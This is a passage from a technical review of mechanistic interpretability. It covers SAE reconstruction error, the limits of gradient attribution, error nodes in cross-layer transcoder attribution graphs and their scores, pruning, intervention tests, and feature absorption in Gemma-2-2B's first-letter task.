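A larger dictionary also has a smaller error term, and at the middle layers almost all of the reduction comes from the linear part. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance across dictionaries of very different sizes, but it fell when L0 rose. At some other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

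Since a larger dictionary can represent more features, Engels and colleagues identify the part of the linear error that disappears with size as absent features. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the FVU of dictionaries with an L0 near 60, which Shi and colleagues give as

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, w^{-0.317}$$

for a dictionary with $w$ latents. At 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal in size. If the nonlinear error stays constant from there, the curve gives the following estimates, with each part shown as a share of the activation's variance.

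| Latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 12% | 3% | 16% | 50% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 6% | 3% | 16% | 62% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 3% | 3% | 16% | 71% |
| No limit | 19% | 0% | 3% | 16% | 84% |

These figures are calculated from the fit, and the last row extrapolates far beyond any trained dictionary. Shi and colleagues warn that such a limit describes the fitted curve and does not prove that the error is irreducible. But within the measured range, a 64-fold increase in dictionary size removes less than a third of the error. Larger dictionaries also have high error on much the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a large dictionary's error quite well.

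Engels and colleagues then tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. One test was to predict each part's squared length from the activation. If a vector is a sum of features with perpendicular unit directions $v_i$, each either off or on at a fixed value $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. A linear readout along $\sum_i s_i v_i$ gives exactly that number. The squared length of a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features should therefore be easy to predict from the activation. The nonlinear error's squared length was harder to predict than the linear error's.

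They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both results suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that additional latents could capture. But both differences are small, and neither SAE explained half of the variance in its target. The linear error evidently contains more than sparse features that the original dictionary was too small to include.

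Nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the rise in next-token loss this reversed. Each part reversed the rise roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps did slightly more than its size predicted. With 16,384 latents, nonlinear error therefore accounts for about half of the rise in loss.

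The same split applies to attribution. Because $B^*$ is a fixed matrix, the error term's first-order credit divides into

$$g \cdot \Delta e = g \cdot B^* \Delta x + g \cdot \Delta(e - B^*x) .$$

The loss experiment averages over ordinary text, so it does not show how these two parts compare for a particular behavior. A grammar task might depend mostly on the linear part even if both matter equally on average.

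### What linear predictability does not prove

Linear error does not reliably indicate missing features, nor does nonlinear error reliably indicate distortion. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for every feature but makes each value 10% too small. With no bias or other error, $\hat{x} = 0.9x$ and $e = 0.1x$. The error is an exact linear function of the activation even though no feature is missing, and all the credit assigned to the error belongs to latents already in the dictionary.

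Engels and colleagues checked for this kind of shrinkage and found some, with reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations. If uniform shrinkage were the full explanation, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was around 0.5, which rules this out. But a dictionary could shrink some latents much more than others, and the resulting error would point in a different direction from the activation and could still be largely linear.

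Missing features can also end up in the nonlinear error, because features in superposition overlap. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a single dimension stores two sparse features. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. If a dictionary lacked latents for features that overlap this way, the regression would assign part of their contribution to the nonlinear error.

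Simulations by Engels and colleagues support the method in one setting and undermine it in another. They used a real dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every component, then removed latents and added noise. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

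Engels and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and hid some of those directions from a simulated dictionary. With no noise, all of the error consisted of absent features. The reconstruction plus the linear prediction explained less variance when they hid an intermediate number of directions, although it should have explained the same amount however many they hid. Random directions may be a poor model of real activations, as Engels and colleagues point out, but the simulation shows that absent features alone can produce nonlinear error and that the size of this error can vary.

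Another experiment suggests that nonlinear error has sources other than the encoder. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good sparse combination of those directions. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the error arose only because the encoder chose the wrong latents or values, a better search should have reduced it more. Other possible causes are imperfect decoder directions, dense structure in the activation, and features that a linear map cannot isolate.

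The regression score behind the headline percentages is an average that gives every dimension equal weight, however much the error varies in it. Suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average score is 50%, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend not treating the average score as a share of the whole error.

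The error term can be predicted from the activation, so it has structure. This does not show that the structure consists of interpretable features, or that the model uses them.

### Large effects with a gradient of zero

Even a complete account of what is in the error term would leave the problem of measuring its effect. The score from attribution patching is only the first term of an expansion:

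$$m(x + \Delta e) - m(x) \approx g \cdot \Delta e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta e^{\top} H \, \Delta e ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the measure. If $\Delta e$ is perpendicular to $g$, the first term is zero, while the second can be large.

For example, suppose the measure is $m = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the activation on the first input is $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Switching to the second input changes the reconstruction by $(1, 0)$ and the error term by $(0, 2)$. Attribution patching assigns an effect of 1 to the latents and 0 to the error term. But patching the whole activation raises $m$ by 5, and 4 of that comes from the error term.

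*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) studies activation plateaus, which are regions around an activation where small changes at an early layer have little effect on later layers. It reports that artificial activations built from latents lack the plateaus found around real ones. A gradient measured at a real activation may therefore understate the effect of any change large enough to leave the plateau. The finding also shows that adding up plausible latents does not reproduce everything that matters about a real activation, although the artificial activations were not reconstructions of particular inputs.

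Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure the gap in *ScopeSAE* with an SAE that reads one layer for each token, and the layer can differ from token to token. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they score each of layers 3 to 11 by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next token's log probability, then choose the layer with the highest normalized score. They train a single TopK dictionary, with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, on the chosen activations. During evaluation, the reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer.

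Surprisingly, these reconstructions lowered the next-token loss by about 0.20 compared with the original activations. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the error term and the gradient. Its average absolute value was 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected for random vectors in the model's 2,048 dimensions. They then split each error term into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient, and added each part back to the reconstruction.

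| Vector placed in the model | Cross-entropy | Change from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 | 0 |
| Reconstruction plus parallel part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular part | 4.108 | +0.330 |

The perpendicular part has a first-order effect of zero by construction, so a first-order error share would not count it. However, this part contains nearly all of the error term's squared length, since the cosine similarity is about 0.01. Restoring it changed the loss by 0.33, three times as much as restoring the parallel part.

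The part of the error term parallel to the gradient is about 1% of the term's length, a cosine similarity of about 0.01. Such a small similarity is a poor guide to the error share, because in 2,048 dimensions almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a given gradient. Even the original activations had an average similarity of only 0.0329. The error terms were about half as long as the activations, so a rough calculation from the averages puts the size of their first-order effect at a modest 15% of the activations'.

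Zeng and colleagues also varied how much of each part they restored. The loss always rose as they added back more of the perpendicular part and always fell as they added back more of the parallel part. They also expanded the parallel part to include directions that affect the scores of other likely next tokens. With four directions instead of one, restoring the remainder still raised the loss, by 0.351, so the result did not depend on using a single gradient.

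Curvature may not account for all of the 0.33, however. Zeng and colleagues define the gradient at the original activation, but their intervention starts from the reconstruction, where the gradient may differ. They also define it only for the prediction at the same token position. A change at one position can affect later predictions through attention, and the average loss includes those predictions. Some of the 0.33 could therefore be a first-order effect on later tokens that this gradient does not measure.

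The result may not carry over to ordinary dictionaries either. Zeng and colleagues also trained a standard TopK SAE at each of the model's 16 layers, and every one raised the loss, by between 0.070 and 0.389. Adding the whole error term back would therefore improve predictions for those SAEs but worsen them for ScopeSAE. They found that ScopeSAE also lowered the loss in three other models, but reported the split into parallel and perpendicular parts only for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A comparison with matched random vectors, like the one Lee and Heimersheim used, would help show whether the perpendicular part has a special role or whether most vectors of that size would raise the loss.

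The contents of ScopeSAE's error term also depend on how the dictionary was trained. When Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and adjusted only the decoder to match the model's original output probabilities, the reduction of 0.20 in the loss became an increase of 0.07. The adjustment left the latents' values for a given activation unchanged, but it changed their directions and therefore the error term.

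A reconstruction can lower the loss without describing the model more accurately. ScopeSAE reduced the loss by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top prediction was already correct and raised it by 0.144 where that prediction was wrong. The part it left out seems to make the model less confident, which is part of the model's behavior even when it makes predictions worse. An attribution that ignored this part would describe a more confident model than the one under study.

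Integrated gradients can detect some effects that a single gradient misses. In the example with $x_2^2$, averaging the gradient along the change gives the error term its full credit of 4. But the result depends on the path. A path between two prompts changes the latents and the error term together. Removing only the error term moves the activation to a point that may not lie on that path. An error term can therefore account for a small share of the difference between two prompts and still be necessary for the model to perform the task on either of them.

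## Error nodes in the attribution graphs of cross-layer transcoders

Gradient-based scores are approximate because effects between latents usually pass through nonlinear parts of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces some of those parts with a sparse dictionary and holds the rest fixed, so that on a single prompt the direct effects between latents are linear and can be computed exactly. The edges of the resulting attribution graph connect latents, input tokens and error nodes to one another and to the output. The error nodes represent whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and they cannot be traced back any further.

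### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE describes what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP, while in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the MLP there. The CLT computes

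$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} z^{\ell'} .$$

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent of each latent's value. That function levels off, so the penalty does little to shrink values that are already large.

Replacing $y^\ell$ with $\hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer gives a replacement model. This is a demanding test because the CLT was trained on the original model's activations but now receives activations altered by its own earlier errors. Ameisen and colleagues tried it on an 18-layer research model, using prompts whose next token the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, of 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on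 50% of prompts. This CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

Per-layer transcoders matched the original model less often, but the advantage of cross-layer transcoders may not be general. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two types do about equally well as replacements in an image model, and that both get worse when they replace every layer at every token position.

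### Exact agreement on one prompt

A replacement model that changes the answer half the time is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. The attention patterns determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one.
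2. At every layer and token position, they calculate the error term $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ and add it to the CLT's output as a constant.
3. They hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original model. At the first MLP, both models have the same input, and $\hat{y} + e = y$ by definition, so the next layer also receives the same input in both. The same argument applies at each later layer, up to the logits.

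Like the SAE identity, this agreement holds no matter how poor the dictionary is. It would hold even if every latent were zero, but the graph would then contain only tokens and error nodes, and we would learn nothing from it about what the MLPs do.

The remaining nonlinearities are the activation functions of the latents themselves. This makes it possible to calculate the direct effect of one latent on another's score. Suppose latent $s$ has the value $z_s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and latent $t$ reads the residual stream at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge between them is

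$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{(c_s, \ell) \to (c_t, \ell_t)} \, w_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $w_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ adds up all routes from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads through the residual stream and the attention heads, using the recorded attention patterns. It leaves out routes through other MLPs because other nodes represent them. For an error node, the formula is $e^\top J w_t$, and for an input token, the embedding replaces $e$.

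The weights of the edges into a latent add up exactly to its pre-activation value. One backward pass from the latent computes all of these weights, so the computation needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active latents.

Error nodes in these graphs have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because each error is treated as a constant recorded from one run. In the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, an error node could be at either end of an edge. In the original model, the error varies with the MLP's input, the residual stream, which depends on earlier layers and tokens. The graph omits these dependencies, so an explanation can't be traced back past an error node. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms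 when much of the flow starts at error nodes.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out formulas for both, following Ameisen and colleagues. They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for its target, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1:

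$$N_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|} .$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Summing over paths of every length gives the influence of each node on every other:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

Any path traced back from the output $o$ must end at a token or an error node, so their influences on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part:

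$$R = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{ok} .$$

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from error nodes. The score averages $f_v$ over the latents and the output, weighted by influence on the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_v B_{ov} f_v}{\sum_v B_{ov}}, \qquad \text{with } B_{oo} \text{ set to } 1 .$$

Take a small graph in which the output gets 0.7 of its input from a latent and 0.3 from an error node, while the latent gets 0.6 from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of $0.7 \times 0.6$, so the replacement score is 0.42. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the latent has weight 0.7, which gives

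$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.12}{1.7} \approx 0.66 .$$

The gap between completeness and the replacement score widens on longer paths. If every node in a single chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score falls to 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten.

Ameisen and colleagues list both scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary has 10 million latents in total.

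| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These values are not averages, but the averages that Ameisen and colleagues plot over their evaluation prompts also improve most from switching to cross-layer transcoders. Adding latents improves the averages too, with diminishing returns.

Path length may account for much of the difference. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Treating each graph as a uniform chain gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured replacement scores. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT gains more from fewer steps than from less error at each step.

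Fewer steps make a graph easier to read, but the original model may not skip the same steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph of the per-layer transcoders has a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT replaces them with latents in layer 1 that write to many later layers. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the CLT graph describes the mechanism less accurately despite the higher replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

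Like the absolute error share, both scores also understate an error node's share of the net input when the inputs from other latents partly cancel. Suppose a latent receives 1.0 and −0.8 from other latents and 0.2 from an error node. The error node supplies half of the net input of 0.4, but only 10% of the sum of absolute inputs, 2.0, on which the scores depend.

### Measurements on open models

Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each had 32,768 latents per layer, but they differed in the rule for choosing active latents. Per-layer TopK keeps ten latents in every layer, while cross-layer TopK keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers. The scores are averages over 100 prompts whose next token the model predicted correctly. That token also had to be rare, absent from the prompt and not too easy to predict.

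| Rule for active latents | Active per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU dictionary has the worst reconstruction and the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths for influence that would otherwise come from error nodes. FVU also varies widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. With per-layer TopK, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. A path that depends on the middle layers may therefore be affected by much more error than average.

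*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports still higher scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement near 0.8 and completeness near 0.95, though its dictionaries explained only 70% to 80% of the variance. The higher scores don't establish that these dictionaries describe their models better than Anthropic's CLT describes the 18-layer model, because the models, prompts and numbers of active latents all differ. The scores are more useful for comparing dictionaries on the same model and prompts.

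Even then, a higher score may not mean a better explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1, because it would have no reconstruction error. They also kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the resulting MLP outputs. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's in KL divergence than transcoders did, although the FVU was much higher. Adding further terms reduced the FVU without improving the predictions. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the output.

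*Circuit-Diff* (2026) used an editing method called MEMIT to change a fact in a model's weights, then built graphs of the edited model with the CLT trained for the unedited one. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighboring facts. Training the CLT further on general text did not restore the replacement score.

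The researchers conclude that error nodes had come to account for what the old dictionary could no longer represent. The error correction still makes each local replacement model match the edited model exactly, so the problem shows up only in the scores, and completeness would barely have indicated it.

### What pruning discards

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges by their share of the target node's input, weighted by that node's own influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the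 graphs manageable.

After pruning, discarded nodes count as error in the scores. Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input comes from outside the visible latents and tokens. Researchers can recover some of it by raising the threshold, which restores discarded latents along with their labels and inputs. The part from error nodes in the full graph stays unexplained at any threshold.

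The diagrams in published case studies show even less. Ameisen and colleagues group similar latents by hand and draw only the groups they find most relevant. They chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that detect a math problem.

Other researchers select nodes differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same 80% and 98% thresholds on Qwen-3 models but computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential latent nodes. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia applies both scores to the latents a user has grouped. A replacement score can therefore refer to a full graph, a pruned graph or a set of latents chosen by hand, and scores for these different selections are not comparable.

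### Testing the graph by changing latents

The two models can agree exactly on one prompt and still respond differently to a change. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and the dictionary predicts $0.6x$. At $x = 1$ the error is 0.4, so the local model computes $0.6x + 0.4$, which correctly gives 1. If an intervention raises $x$ to 2, the MLP outputs 4, but the local model outputs 1.6 because it still adds 0.4 when the true error is now 2.8.

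Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing latents in the original model. They choose a range of layers, alter how much a group of latents contributes to the MLP outputs there, and run the model onward from the last of these layers, keeping attention patterns fixed. One of their graphs describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. Reversing the sign of the latents for the final 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

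Such tests are easier to pass than they look. One latent's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, because the test uses the same directions and the same fixed attention patterns. Only effects that pass through further latents really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually change several latents at once, often by more than their original values, and pick the range of layers with the strongest effect. They describe this degree of validation as very coarse.

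Their broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in turn and measured the relative change in later latents. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. They then made the same interventions in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

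With larger dictionaries, the CLT predicted the direction of the changes slightly less accurately and, over several layers, their size much less accurately, even though reconstruction and both graph scores had improved. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization causes the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as accurately as the CLT, despite the CLT's much better replacement score.

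Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related problem with per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B. They compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In late layers, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's response at least as well as the full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from latents that nearly copy a single neuron. The other latents may improve the reconstruction without describing how the MLP reacts to a change, which would make their edges in a graph less reliable.

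### Cases in which the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues attribute reconstruction error partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents, but Engels and colleagues found that much of the nonlinear error remained in larger SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks for malware in a message with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refuses. Latents related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what in the message led to the refusal. They find this unsurprising because the message is unlike typical text and the CLT probably predicts the model's activations poorly on it. This seriously limits attempts to explain unusual behavior, since error nodes are likely to matter most on unusual prompts.

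Other gaps in a graph produce no error nodes. A graph normally includes only active latents, so it omits latents that matter because they were suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, recognizing a familiar name suppresses latents that would lead the model to say it can't answer. To find these latents, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts containing known names with prompts containing unknown ones.

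The fixed attention patterns leave out even more. When the model has to choose the year in which World War II ended, its graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step affects the output through the attention patterns. The patterns are copied from the original run without an error term, so neither score counts what the graph fails to explain about them. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also include latents for attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

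## A spelling task in which specific latents take the credit of general ones

Error nodes mark where an explanation in terms of latents is incomplete. But attribution can be misleading even when a dictionary reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the error term then gives no sign of the problem. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B on the task of naming a word's first letter. Because of feature absorption, a term they coined, a latent for a specific word sometimes received the credit one would expect to go to a general latent for the letter.

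### The first-letter experiment

Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with "D". The words are single tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Gemma-2-2B performs the task well for tokens of any length. The output measure $m$ is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

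Chanin and colleagues studied the residual stream at the word itself, before attention moves the letter information to the end of the prompt. As a reference for what a first-letter latent should do, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of an activation with one learned direction. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. Then, in each public Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the direction of each probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple.

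In every dictionary, these latents were worse than the probes at classifying words by first letter, even though they look like first-letter detectors. When L0 was low, they rarely fired on words that start with a different letter but missed many that start with the right one, whereas latents in dictionaries with a high L0 fired on most of the right words and many wrong ones too.

At layer 3, in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other variants of the word, such as "SHORT".

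Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Setting it to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the small part of its direction that lies along the probe and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so the spelling of "short" depends on that part.

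In the attribution scores for this prompt, a latent for "short" ranks first and no latent for S appears. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the model has memorized the first letter of this particular word, but the relevant part of the latent lies along the same direction the model uses for other S words.

In another test, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another letter. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this edit worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain part of this pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

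### Why training for sparsity favors absorption

Let the unit vector $p$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and let $c$ be the direction of a specific one, such as the word "short". Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, each feature has the value 1 when present, and the specific feature is present only when the general one is. If we ignore everything else in the activation, it is 0, $p$ or $p + c$.

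A dictionary with one latent along $p$ and another along $c$ reconstructs all three cases perfectly, but it needs two active latents for $p + c$. Another dictionary also reconstructs them perfectly and needs only one active latent for $p + c$. Its specific latent points along $p + c$. Its general latent still has the decoder direction $p$, but its encoder direction is $p - c$. On the activation $p + c$, the general latent's score is $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0$, so it does not activate.

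There is a continuous path between these two dictionaries. Let $\delta$ be the amount of $p$ that the specific latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1. On the activation $p + c$, the general latent has the value $1 - \delta$. With decoder directions of unit length, the specific latent has the direction and value

$$d = \frac{c + \delta p}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}, \qquad z = \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} .$$

The reconstruction is $(1 - \delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$ for every $\delta$, so the error term is always zero. The sum of the two values, which a ReLU SAE pays for through its sparsity penalty, is

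$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} .$$

This sum falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. *A is for Absorption* proves the same result for decoder directions that need not have unit length, where the sum falls from 2 to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

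However, experiments with artificial data support the argument. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and recovered the other two features.

They also found absorption with a BatchTopK rule, which has no sparsity penalty. Under this rule, using one latent instead of two frees a place in the selection for another latent, so absorption can improve reconstruction.

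Absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the size of the general feature vary a little, the general latent fired weakly on the overlap, at 0.22, while the specific latent fired at 1.27. The formulas above give these values for $\delta = 0.78$. A single latent with a fixed direction cannot reproduce a changing ratio of $p$ to $c$, so the general latent makes up the difference.

Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When 5% of its occurrences were without the general feature, the values on the overlap were 0.67 and 1.05, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.33$. Absorption then leaves an error, because the specific latent adds some of $p$ even when the general feature is absent. This doesn't happen in spelling, since "short" always starts with S.

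### How the credit moves

Suppose the output measure has a gradient $g$ with $g \cdot p = 1$ and $g \cdot c = 0.2$, so the answer depends mostly on the general feature. The total effect of changing the activation from 0 to $p + c$ is 1.2. Attribution splits this total into $1 - \delta$ for the general latent and $0.2 + \delta$ for the specific latent.

| Dictionary | General latent | Specific latent | Error term | Total |
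|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption ($\delta = 0$) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Partial absorption ($\delta = 0.78$) | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

All three dictionaries produce the same reconstruction of every input, so they have the same FVU, effect on the model's loss and error share in this comparison. The shift in credit therefore does not change any of these measures.

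The attribution is stranger when the two words start with the same letter, because absorption can give the "starts with S" latent a large score even though the first letter hasn't changed. Suppose the changed input replaces "short" with another S word that has no latent of its own, so the activation goes from $p + c$ to $p$. The true effect is −0.2. Without absorption, the specific latent receives −0.2 and the general latent receives 0. With full absorption, the specific latent switches off and receives −1.2, while the general latent switches on and receives 1.0.

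These opposing scores also increase the denominator of the absolute error share. An error term that contributed 0.1 to this comparison would have an absolute share of 33% without absorption and 4% with it.

Averaging over prompts can hide the absorbing latents. If 20 of 100 words that begin with S each have their own absorbing latent, the general latent has an average score of 0.8, and each absorbing latent has an average of $1.2 / 100 = 0.012$. A circuit built with a threshold of 0.1, as Marks and colleagues build theirs, would include the general latent but none of the absorbing ones, so it would work on 80 words and fail on the other 20. Absorption might also contribute to Li and Subramani's finding that few latents recur across the prompts of a task, although they did not test for it.

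### Measuring how often it happens

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues use the following procedure for each letter:

1. They find the main latents for the letter. They start with the latent that best predicts it and add another as long as this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital L and lowercase l.
2. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, they take a random sample of 200.
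3. They estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these words, using integrated gradients. A word counts as a case of absorption if one latent's ablation lowers $m$ by at least 1.0 more than any other's and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

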